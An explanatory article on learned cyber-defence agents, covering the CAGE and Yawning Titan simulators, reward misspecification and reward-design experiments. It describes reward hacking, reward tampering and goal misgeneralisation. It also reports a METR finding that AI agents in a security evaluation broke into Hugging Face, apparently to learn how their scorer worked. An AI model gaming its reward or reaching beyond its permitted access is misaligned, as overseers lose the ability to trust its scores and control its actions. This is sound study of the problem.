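# Learned agents that allocate defensive resources: misspecified rewards and changing threats

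## Defence as an allocation problem that an agent learns

Learned defensive agents are computer programs that decide where to send limited protective effort, using a rule learned through trial and error. Most research on them concerns computer networks, where attacks can move faster than human analysts. During training, the program receives a number called the reward after each decision and adjusts its rule to earn more reward. This works only if the reward reflects what the people responsible for the defence care about and later attackers resemble the ones in training, and either condition can fail.

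The allocation problem is older than the software that learns to solve it. A wildlife reserve may be divided into three hundred squares, with enough rangers to patrol ten a day. A company may have four hundred unpatched flaws in its software and engineers who can fix twenty a week. A defender may have a network of a dozen machines, some perhaps already controlled by an intruder, and be able to do one thing to one machine at each time step: inspect it, clean it, rebuild it or set a trap on it. In each case, the defender's effort is limited and an adversary chooses where to attack.

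Today's allocation changes what the defender faces tomorrow, so it is not enough to rank the targets each day and work down the list. Rangers who clear the snares from one valley may push the poachers into the next. Engineers who spend the week on one flaw leave another open, and an intruder who comes in through it can reach several other systems before the next round of patches. On the network, an attacker may use a machine that the defender ignores at step 5 to attack the main server at step 8.

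*Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem to a game. It builds on Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders split their forces over several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In the paper's version, the forces stand on the nodes of a graph and can move only one link per turn. The defender moves first, and the attacker sees that move before making its own (a Stackelberg game). The defender loses as soon as attackers outnumber defenders at any node that matters. In one worked example, the defender has two units on each of three nodes, and the attacker has two units, both on the third node. The attacker shifts one unit to the second node. The defender then pulls a unit off the third node, which leaves a split of three, two and one. The attacker moves its unit back and takes the third node, two against one. If the defender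 had stood still, the attacker could never have outnumbered it anywhere. The defender had three times as many units but lost because of one bad reallocation, and the harm appeared only after the attacker's next move.

For a given graph, Guan and colleagues can compute the smallest ratio of defending to attacking resources that guarantees a successful defence, because both sides' positions are visible and the rules of movement are known. Someone defending a real network has neither advantage, which is a large part of the reason to use learning.

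### States, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards, has a standard vocabulary for such problems. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including which machines the intruder controls, with what privileges, and where the traps are. An *action* is a choice open to the defender. After each action, the state changes, partly by chance and partly through the attacker's move, and the *reward function* returns a number. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An *episode* is one complete run, which ends after a fixed number of steps or at an event such as a win or a loss.

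Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, set this out as a Markov decision process. It has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R holds the rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

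G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a penalty a hundred steps further off still has about 37 per cent of its weight. With γ at 0.9 it has practically none. So whoever sets γ has already taken a view on how much a slow intrusion matters, whether they meant to or not.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. In this framework, the environment is everything except the defender, so P depends on the attacker as well as on the machines and the ordinary users. If attackers change their habits, P changes, and the policy that was best under the old P may not be best under the new one. In *SoK*, a review of 66 papers that apply these methods to security, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) point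 out that adversaries who adapt break the usual assumption of fixed transition probabilities.

Defenders also rarely see the state. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces an intrusion in which an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks exactly like an intruder's reconnaissance, and the defender gets an alert either way. A *partially observable* Markov decision process handles this by adding a set of possible observations and a rule for how likely each one is, given the true state and the action. The agent then has to act on the observations alone. Those observations can miss stolen passwords, for example, which an attacker can hold for a long time without producing any signal. McFadden and colleagues explain that such an agent needs some form of memory, either an explicit running estimate of the hidden state or a neural network that carries information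 forward from one step to the next.

### How trial and error turns rewards into a policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is among the most widely used training algorithms in cyber defence and serves as the example here. The policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for every action. At the start these probabilities are more or less arbitrary. The program uses them to play a batch of episodes and records each observation, action and reward. Meanwhile a second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward usually follows from a given situation.

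Training then compares the rewards that followed an action with the critic's prediction. Suppose the defender rebuilt a machine at step 12, the rewards over the rest of the episode came to −8, and the critic had predicted −15. The difference of 7 points is called the *advantage*. Because it is positive, training adjusts the weights of the policy network to make rebuilding more probable in similar situations; a negative advantage would make it less probable. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula: each update follows the average of ∇log π(a | s) × A(s, a), where the first factor is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely, and the second is the advantage. PPO also clips each update so that one lucky batch of episodes cannot change the policy too much in a single step.

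Learning a defence takes many repetitions. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained each defender in episodes of 100 steps. Training took 5,000 episodes on a network of two machines and 25,000 on a network of fifty.

Nothing in this loop refers to intruders or damage. The reward is the only information the training procedure has about what the defence is for, so two reward functions can produce quite different defenders from the same network and the same attacker. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, note that an agent needs rewards in training and evaluation, but that a pre-trained agent working on a real network neither receives nor requires them. If the reward was wrong, the agent's weights already contain the error by then, and there is no later score that would reveal it.

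### Two simulated networks

Much of the evidence about rewards and changing attackers comes from two *cyber gyms*, simulated networks for training agents. By convention, the defender is called blue and the attacker red.

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simpler one, Yawning Titan, which the UK government produced. It represents a network as a graph, with machines as nodes and possible connections as links. The designers left out operating systems, passwords and protocols so that researchers could try new methods quickly. Each machine has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, and separate markers for whether the defender has isolated it, whether the attacker controls it, and whether the defender has detected the compromise. Depending on the settings, the defender can reduce a machine's vulnerability,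 scan the network, remove the attacker from a machine, reset a machine, deploy a decoy, or cut a machine off and reconnect it later.

Attacks succeed by a formula. An attacker of skill *k* against a machine of vulnerability *v* scores

100 × k² / (k + 1 − v)

and gets in if the score is at least as high as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore has a 25 per cent chance against a machine of vulnerability 0.5, and a 50 per cent chance against one of vulnerability 1. Bates and colleagues simplified matters further. They put the machines in a line, let the attacker enter at a fixed point, and made every attack succeed; their attacker strikes on 90 per cent of its turns and otherwise does nothing. All this is a long way from a real intrusion. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Cyber Defence*, object that the actions on both sides do not map onto realistic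 ones, which is fair, though it matters less when the point of an experiment is to compare two reward functions and hold everything else still.

CAGE Challenge 2 looks more like a workplace. It began as a public competition under The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it runs on a simulator called CybORG. The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets:

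- a user subnet with five ordinary machines;
- an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own machine;
- an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server, on which production depends.

Firewalls stop an attacker from moving directly from the user machines to the operational subnet, so the attacker has to go through the enterprise servers. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the defender's options. The defender may pick one per time step.

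| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sleep | Nothing |
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for signs of activity |
| Analyse | Examines one machine closely |
| Decoy (eight kinds) | Sets up a fake service on one machine to slow the attacker; some kinds do not work on some machines |
| Remove | Clears the attacker from one machine, but fails if the attacker already has full administrator ("root") access |
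| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state, even against root access, at a cost |

Eleven of these options need a target, and there are 13 possible targets, which makes 143 actions, or 145 with sleep and monitor. The observation is 52 bits, four for each host. Two of the four record whether the defender has noticed a scan or an exploit there, and the other two record the level of access the attacker seems to have. The score adds up penalties for machines under the attacker's control, every use of restore, and disruption of the operational server, which is penalised most heavily.

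The attacker starts with a foothold on one user machine, and the defender cannot remove it. To advance, it must discover the machines on a subnet, find out what services a machine runs, exploit one of them, and escalate to root access. With root access on the operational server, it can start to disrupt the factory. The attacker follows one of three scripts. *B-line* knows the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. *Meander* doesn't know the layout, and tries to gain root access on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. The third script does nothing, to test whether defenders react to threats that are not there. B-line and Meander are easy to tell apart, since Foley and colleagues found that only Meander scans two different hosts within the first four steps. A human intruder would probably be harder to identify.

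*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) also found faults in the original simulator. It confused one type of decoy with another, some intrusions never showed up in the defender's observations, and only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a lost machine. Because of a programming error, then, a defender trained on it learned from a score that missed part of the damage. The paper's repaired and simplified version, MiniCAGE, runs up to about a thousand times faster when many copies run in parallel. Bates and colleagues use it for their CAGE experiments, with B-line as the attacker.

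### Why the training happens in simulation

Training an agent on a live network would be slow. On Du and Kiekintveld's test network the defender acts every five seconds, so 2.5 million steps would take about 145 days, and researchers normally repeat a training run many times because the results vary. Training would also interrupt people's work, because an agent in the early stages cuts off and reboots machines more or less at random. It also requires an attacker who will break in thousands of times on request.

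Agents trained in simulation face what engineers call the sim-to-real gap, which Hicks and colleagues divide into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The second comes from how the designers translate the job of defence into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, and it would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly. They warn in particular about two problems. An agent can learn to exploit artefacts, which are quirks of a simulator that do not exist anywhere else, and it can end up with a brittle policy if the simulated attackers are too simple or too predictable.

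The agent learns from a simulator, and a simulator with a scripted attacker is an explicit model of how networks and attackers behave. This somewhat weakens a common argument for learning. Bates and colleagues, like many in the field, see learning as promising because the agent needs no such model, which would go out of date as attackers evolve, but the simulator can go out of date for the same reason. Learning does remove the need to work out the best response by hand.

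Dudman and Bull explain that a typical trained defender has an input for every feature of every host and an output for every possible action on every host. When someone adds a machine, the neural network no longer fits, and the defender needs a new architecture and more training. They instead represent the computer network as a graph and compress it into a fixed-size summary, so that one policy can serve networks of different shapes.

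### How far such agents have come by late 2026

Trained defenders work in simulation. Kiely and colleagues were able to evaluate sixteen of the eighteen entries to CAGE Challenge 2, and concluded that deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) is a suitable candidate for this kind of defence. The wider literature has methodological problems, however. McFadden and colleagues checked the 66 papers they reviewed for eleven pitfalls and found at least two in every paper, with an average of 5.8.

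Emulated networks, which run real software on virtual machines, are a harder test, and they have been slow to arrive. CybORG's designers planned an emulator alongside the simulator, but according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024), the public release contains only the simulator, and work on the emulator has stopped. Others have since built their own. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender directly on eight emulated hosts in three days. They call their testbed an "operational network", but state that they do not mean a production network with real users and attackers. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) moved agents from a simulator to a range of 37 virtual machines, where human operators still achieved the lowest costs.

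The UK's main research effort in this area, the government-funded Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, ran from March 2022 to March 2025 and got about as far as demonstrations on realistic hardware. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), published by Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led the concepts research, describes a demonstration on a "representative" military industrial control system, a stand-in for the operational computers that run physical machinery. The article reports evidence of feasibility and remaining challenges for operational use.

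Armed forces and security agencies are moving towards autonomous defence, but the agents they describe seem to be of a different kind. Under Project Griffin, the US Army wants agents that adjust firewalls and patch vulnerabilities by themselves, with a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The Army also asks bidders to keep token costs low, which suggests systems built on language models, since suppliers bill for these by the token. A policy network trained with PPO on a simulated network would have no such costs. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that a US Army task force has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans a national "Cyber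 Shield" of red and blue agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists requirements that include AI reliable and explainable enough for production use at scale, which suggests that the NCSC does not regard this as settled.

It is hard to establish from public sources whether any organisation already runs a reward-trained defender on a live network, since one that did would have good reasons to keep quiet. Nyberg and colleagues see potential in the approach but say it needs significant work before it is of practical use. Some of that work is political rather than technical. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can, and borrows a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that the problems of offence are technical and those of defence political. Before a defender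 can be trained, somebody has to decide how many hours of downtime a contained intrusion is worth and express the answer as a number in the reward function.

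## What a security reward should measure and how it can be wrong

A reward function is a guess, written as a sum, at what the people responsible for a defence want. Hicks and colleagues say network defence aims to minimise an attacker's disruption while ordinary users carry on working. Simulator designers cannot reward that directly, so they give weights to things they can count, such as compromised machines and rebuilt machines. They hope the policy with the highest total is also the one they would have chosen.

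### When a reward counts as misspecified

Take one environment E: a particular network with its users and its attacker. Let J(π) be the value of the true objective when the defender follows policy π in E, and let π_R be the policy that earns the most reward there. The loss due to the reward function is

L = max J(π) − J(π_R)

where the maximum runs over every policy the defender could follow within its budget. If L is zero, the reward picks out a best policy, and it doesn't matter whether its numbers resemble the objective. If L is above zero, the reward is misspecified in E. Where several policies tie for the highest reward, it is safest to count the worst of them, since nothing in training favours the others.

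McFadden and colleagues give the example of a network defence that locks every account. Suppose a company has 200 accounts, and its reward subtracts one point per day for each account an intruder is using. The company also counts half a point of harm per day for each honest user who cannot log in, but the reward omits this.

| Policy | Hijacked accounts | Honest users locked out | Reward | True objective |
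|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock nothing | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Lock suspicious accounts | 1 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Lock everything | 0 | 200 | 0 | −100 |

Locking everything earns the highest reward, so L is −3 − (−100), or 97 points a day. McFadden and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to detect because the agent's rewards look excellent.

The harm from a misspecified reward depends on the environment as well as the reward. CAGE Challenge 2 gives the same penalty for a compromised operational host as for a compromised user machine, although an attacker on the operational host is fewer steps from the server that runs the factory. Bates and colleagues expect this to cause problems against an attacker who takes that route, but it may do no harm if the attacker never does.

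### Failures that look similar from outside

Misspecification is a fault in the reward function that exists before training starts. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through that fault without achieving the objective. If an agent never happens to try locking every account, it does not hack the reward, but the reward is still misspecified. Reward hacking requires no cunning, because training makes any behavior that earned reward more likely.

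A defender can also do badly because it has learned badly. If π̂ is the policy that training actually produced, its total shortfall splits in two:

max J(π) − J(π̂) = L + [J(π_R) − J(π̂)]

The part in brackets comes from training, and imperfect training can make a large difference even when the reward is fixed. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, studied the fourth CAGE challenge, in which a team of agents defends a larger network. They retrained KEEP, one of its two reference defenders, from three random seeds with the same reward, and the final scores ranged from −317 to −190. The part in brackets can also be negative. In the accounts example, a half-trained agent that locks only suspicious accounts scores 97 points better than a fully trained one, so further training would make the company worse off.

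Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for instance by editing the log from which a script calculates the score. It can happen even when the reward function itself is flawless. A related case arose in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents had to attack rather than defend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked.

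In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent learns to pursue a different aim that earned the same reward in training. Suppose every simulated attacker enters through the same machine. The aims "keep intruders away from the main server" and "keep rebuilding that machine" may then earn equal reward throughout training. When a later intruder enters elsewhere, a defender that learned the narrower aim keeps rebuilding the wrong machine.

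Running the trained policy in the new conditions and computing its reward there can show whether the agent learned the wrong aim or was trained on a misspecified reward. An agent with the wrong aim will score badly, while one with a misspecified reward can score well even as damage increases.

### Why security is hard to score

Bates and colleagues point out that a network never reaches a state in which the defender has definitively won. Success means that incidents don't happen, but a month with no detected incidents could mean that the defence is good, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder went unnoticed.

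The last possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to compute a reward from a real network. Suppose one network in ten has an intruder and the monitoring catches 60 per cent of them. Then 6 networks in every 100 raise an alarm and lose points, while 4 compromised networks get full marks. If the monitoring deteriorates and catches only 30 per cent, the average score improves, although just as many networks have an intruder. Simulators avoid this by counting compromises from the true state, including those the defender has not seen. That is fine for training, but the same count cannot be computed on a live network.

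A reward also has to weigh protection against service, because almost any action a defender takes against an intruder also affects the people who work on the machine. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. CAGE Challenge 4 includes such users, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that the defenders lose points whenever these users cannot use the network's resources. The penalty is the same whether the attacker caused the outage or the defender did, by blocking a connection or restoring a machine, which is closer to what an organisation would want.

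### Missing terms and wrong exchange rates

The policy that locks every account exploits a reward that had no term for honest users. Other omissions can be harder to spot. In CAGE 2, the penalty for a compromised machine applies only when the attacker has root access, so the defender receives no penalty even if an intruder has ordinary user access to every machine on the network. This is reasonable if the fear is that production will stop, because the attacker needs root access to disrupt the operational server. If the fear is data theft, the penalty leaves out much of the harm, since an intruder using a clerk's account can read whatever the clerk can read.

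A reward can include every relevant term and still give them the wrong relative weights. Bates and colleagues summarise a reward function from the public code of Yawning Titan, leaving out some of its caveats. The agent loses 10 points for isolating a machine, 8 for adding a deceptive one and 1 for restoring one. It gains half a point for doing nothing. It loses a point for each compromised machine, but only once the attacker holds more than 30 per cent of the network.

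On those terms, an idle defender of fifty machines gains half a point at every step while the attacker holds fifteen of them. Once the sixteenth falls, an idle defender loses 15.5 points a step. The reward therefore favours keeping the intruder just below the threshold, which is an odd goal for a defender. Isolation carries the same penalty as ten restores, and Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for any of these magnitudes. It is hard to see how the designers could have justified them, because the right values depend on whose network is being defended, and Yawning Titan's networks do not represent any particular organisation's.

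### The CAGE 2 penalties worked through

CAGE 2 has fewer terms, so it is possible to follow their consequences by hand. The challenge's organisers, Kiely and colleagues, give the defender's reward at each step as

R = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × disruption

Here "hosts" and "servers" count the machines of each type on which the attacker has root access. "Restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine on that step, and "disruption" is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from "hosts" excludes the attacker's permanent foothold. The best possible total is zero. Foley and colleagues list the same penalties, as does *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025), although its table refers to breaches in general rather than root access.

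Now suppose the attacker has root access on one user machine and spreads no further. Remove fails against root access, so the defender can either restore the machine and lose 1 point, or leave it and lose 0.1 points on each remaining step. Restoring loses fewer points only if more than 10 steps remain.

| Steps left | User machine: leave it | User machine: restore it | Server: leave it | Server: restore it |
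|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −10 | −1 |
| 20 | −2 | −1 | −20 | −1 |

The best-scoring policy therefore leaves the user machine under the attacker's control when fewer than ten steps remain. The organisers ran episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, so this applies to nearly a third of a 30-step episode. Foley and colleagues mention that a restore occasionally fails. If restores worked nine times in ten, the break-even point would move from ten steps to just over eleven.

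The discount factor can matter far more than that. With γ at 0.99, restoring still increases the discounted return if at least 11 steps remain. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 on every step forever adds up to exactly 1 point, which is the penalty for restoring, so restoring cannot increase the return in any finite episode.

The defender's 52-bit observation doesn't include the time step, so a policy that responds only to the current observation cannot adjust when the episode is nearly over. An agent with memory could count the steps, but one without it has to follow the same rule throughout the episode. For that agent, the value of restoring a machine depends on how long the machine stays clean. An attacker who already knows the machine needs one exploit and one escalation to regain root access, so a restore might avoid two steps of penalties, totaling 0.2, while incurring a penalty of 1.

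All this depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker spreads no further. Let d be the number of disruptions that restoring the machine would prevent on average. The restore is then worthwhile when 0.1n + 10d is greater than 1. With five steps left, d need only exceed 0.05, a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a single disruption. Preventing disruptions can easily justify cleaning a user machine by itself in the middle of an episode, but not right at the end, because an attacker on a user machine normally needs at least five more actions to disrupt the operational server: an exploit and an escalation on an enterprise server, the same again on the operational server, and then the disruption itself.

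The arithmetic is harmless if the true objective stops at step 100, but a real network has no final step. Hicks and colleagues observe that fixed-length episodes push agents towards short-term wins, and that some attackers gain access months or years before they use it. A final penalty of 1 point for every machine still compromised would remove this incentive, but it would not settle whether one restore is as bad as ten steps of a compromised user machine. Bates and colleagues identify that equivalence as a source of bias, because it steers agents towards restoring the servers and neglecting the user machines an attacker has to pass through.

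### Proxies the agent can influence, and simulators that miscount

Sometimes no choice of weights will help, because the reward measures a stand-in for what matters and the agent can change one without the other. Suppose the defender gets a point each time it removes an intruder. It gets nothing for using a decoy that keeps the attacker out altogether, but if it leaves a machine open, it gets a point every time the attacker returns and is removed again. Raising the reward from one point to five only increases the incentive to leave the machine open.

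Hicks and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a metric stops being a reliable measure once it becomes the target of optimisation. Among defenders who are trying to protect a network, more removals may well go with better protection. But training searches for the most removals across all possible policies, including many that no sensible defender would try, and among those, more removals may go with worse protection. For the same reason, Hicks and colleagues do not accept average reward as evidence that a defender is good. They want evaluators to examine the network itself and record which machines the attacker reached and how.

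The remaining errors are in the simulator, where the reward may be specified correctly but the program computes something else. For example, Emerson and colleagues found a bug in the original CAGE 2 that let some exploits go unpenalised. A defender trained in that version could in principle raise its score by steering the attacker towards those exploits.

The timing of the reward calculation can cause a subtler version of this problem. Bates and colleagues describe a step in which the attacker brings the number of compromised machines to three and the defender then cleans one. Because the simulator computes the reward at the end of the step, it counts only two. If the attacker takes a machine and loses it within the same step, neither the reward nor the observation records the compromise. This omission could matter because an intruder may need only a moment to copy a password.

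Rice and colleagues found a larger fault in CAGE 4. An action there can take several steps, and the simulator discards any new order to an agent that is still busy. But it subtracts one point for a discarded restore, as if the restore had taken place. The documented observation does not include whether the agent is busy, and the reward tables in the challenge's README file omit the penalty. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the other reference defender, avoid the penalty because their developers wrote code that checks whether an agent is busy.

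When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 146 points per episode from its usual level of around −131, even though the same actions ran on the network at every step. They also tested a hand-written rule that made more recoveries than KEEP. By KEEP's own criterion, the rule was right 65 per cent of the time when it restored a machine, compared with 46 per cent for KEEP. When the rule sent its orders without waiting for agents to be free, it finished 333 points behind KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalty.

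Even without discarded orders, the restore penalty makes up 41 per cent of KEEP's total loss under the standard attacker, and about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Penalizing restores that are carried out may be good policy, since rebuilding a machine interrupts somebody's work. But anyone who took the README's tables as a full description of the reward would have misunderstood what the comparison between the two defenders measured.

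### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Designers often knowingly add reward terms that are not part of the objective. An untrained defender may take thousands of episodes to connect an early mistake with a disruption fifty steps later, and a small penalty for each machine lost in between gives it earlier feedback. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving towards its destination, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap.

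Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it is. Whenever the environment moves from state s to state s′, add to the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first step of an episode then contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), after discounting. The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so that after T steps all that remains is

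γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In episodes that end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. In tasks that never end, the first term goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded. Either way only −Φ(s₀) is left, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given starting state. The ranking of policies therefore does not change, and riding in circles earns no extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

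The running penalties in CAGE 2 do not have this form. Suppose a user machine's clean state has a potential of zero and γ is 0.99. To subtract 0.1 for every step the machine stays compromised, the compromised state would need a potential of 10, but the formula would then add 9.9 to the defender's reward when the machine is first compromised. So if the true objective were only to keep the factory running, these penalties could change the best policy. If time under the attacker's control is itself a harm, they are part of the objective rather than shaping. Potential-based shaping also cannot correct a wrong objective. Whatever potential the company in the earlier example added, its best-scoring policy would still be to lock every account.

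Another difficulty is that Φ depends on the state, which a network defender does not see. Mathematically, this matters less because the cancellation also works when Φ depends on other quantities. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the result for potentials that depend on the history of states. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), a study of how to track down the source of a smell, shows it for potentials based on the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states.

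Finding a potential that helps the defender learn is hard. In a simulator, designers can compute Φ from the true state, but the added reward then changes with events the agent cannot observe. A hidden intrusion, for example, lowers the reward on a step when no alert fires, and the agent has little way of telling which of its actions to connect with the drop.

Computing Φ from the alerts instead would penalize the defender as soon as a scan uncovers an intruder and return the points only later. In theory, the best policy would stay the same, but early in training the agent would learn that scanning brings a penalty, which would discourage useful scans.

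A potential based on beliefs largely avoids this problem, provided the beliefs are accurate. Thirteen machines with three possible levels of access each have about 1.6 million combinations, and the probability assigned to each combination depends on assumptions about how the attacker behaves. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential can be constructed for cyber defence. Several of their own reward functions omit guidance and score only a few outcomes.

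## Experiments on reward design in simulated networks

A reward function can express the right goal and still train a poor defender, so comparing rewards requires training agents on each one and testing how well they defend. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) did this in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, using the agent that had won CAGE Challenge 2. They changed the size of its penalties, retrained it 15 times for each change, and scored every version with the original CAGE 2 penalties.

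In one experiment, dividing all the penalties by ten hardly changed the final score against the B-line attacker, but lowered it from −17.0 to −43.7 over 100 steps against Meander. Because the penalties kept their proportions, the best policy stayed the same, so the loss must have come from training. A small positive reward for every step without a penalty made no significant difference. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching states it cannot yet predict, did not improve on the original agent.

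The scoring in these experiments was also a reward function, with the same debatable relative weights for penalties as CAGE 2. An agent that defended the network better in ways those penalties did not measure would have looked worse.

### Five rewards and one yardstick

In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues avoided this by counting compromised machines directly in the simulator. Their *ground truth score* for time step t is

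Score(t) = max(m_during, m_end)

where m_during is the number of compromised machines partway through the step, after one side has moved, and m_end is the number once both have. Lower is better. The score includes a machine that the attacker takes and loses within a single step, and it does not depend on which reward the agent trained on.

They compared five rewards. Three are sparse and two are dense.

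| Reward (name in the paper) | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network (sparse positive) | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Total loss (sparse negative) | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Combined (sparse positive-negative) | Both of the above | Both of the above |
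| Per machine (dense negative) | −1 for each compromised machine | Not used |
| Complex (complex dense negative) | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 penalties |

In Yawning Titan the networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. The defender could scan and restore, and in half the experiments it could also place decoys. Bates and colleagues also varied who moves first within a step. The attacker always moves first in one version, and the defender always does in another. In a third, which they call random, the order is random in the first step and then alternates from step to step. Moves might then run attacker, defender, defender, attacker, attacker, defender, so the attacker regularly gets two turns in a row.

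The researchers trained 25 defensive agents from different random seeds for each combination and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. PPO in Yawning Titan alone accounted for 3,750 of these agents.

The best possible score is easy to work out when the attacker and defender move in a fixed order. If the attacker moves first, it takes over a machine on the 90 per cent of steps when it attacks, and a perfect defender restores that machine at once, so the best score is 0.9. If the defender moves first and has decoys, it can block every attack in advance and score 0.

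Ordinary scoring can miss much of an attacker's success. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the clean-network reward earned the full 100 points per episode, as if the network had never been compromised, by restoring a machine on every step. Their ground truth score was 0.90 because the attacker held a machine at some moment in about 90 of every 100 steps.

Averages can also hide rare disasters, so Bates and colleagues report *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance. It is the average outcome within the worst few per cent of cases. For a score X where high numbers are bad, the version for the worst 5 per cent is

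CVaR = E[X | X ≥ q]

where q is the value that 95 per cent of episodes stay below. With 1,000 test episodes, this is the average of the worst 50. Suppose two defenders both have q equal to 3 machines, but beyond that point one typically loses 4 machines and the other 40. The cut-off is the same for both, and CVaR separates them.

### Results in Yawning Titan

These are the averages over all network sizes and orders of play, for PPO agents that could use decoys:

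| Reward | Compromised machines | 95% confidence interval | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 2.00 | 1.38–2.63 | 2.16 |
| Clean network | 2.69 | 2.02–3.36 | 2.87 |
| Complex | 6.21 | 5.10–7.32 | 6.52 |
| Per machine | 6.29 | 5.14–7.44 | 6.60 |
| Total loss | 10.29 | 9.10–11.47 | 10.90 |

The two best sparse rewards clearly outperform both dense ones, but neither sparse reward clearly outperforms the other. The worst 5 per cent of episodes are barely worse than the average because the attacker follows the same script every time and only the timing of its strikes is random. CVaR here therefore measures the risk of a bad run against a familiar attacker, not an unfamiliar one.

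The paper's breakdown by network size lists 8.73 compromised machines for the complex reward on a network of five, which is impossible. The overall average of 6.21 seems unaffected, since it is consistent with the figures for the other four sizes if the true five-machine figure is about 1.65.

The largest network dominates these averages. With 20 machines the combined reward gave a score of 0.69, and with 50 it gave 6.58, nearly all of it from the random order of play. The results for 50 machines in random order were:

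| Reward | Average of 25 runs | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 18.04 | 0.94 |
| Clean network | 26.98 | 0.94 |
| Complex | 31.44 | 27.34 |
| Per machine | 32.39 | 27.67 |
| Total loss | 33.10 | 27.00 |

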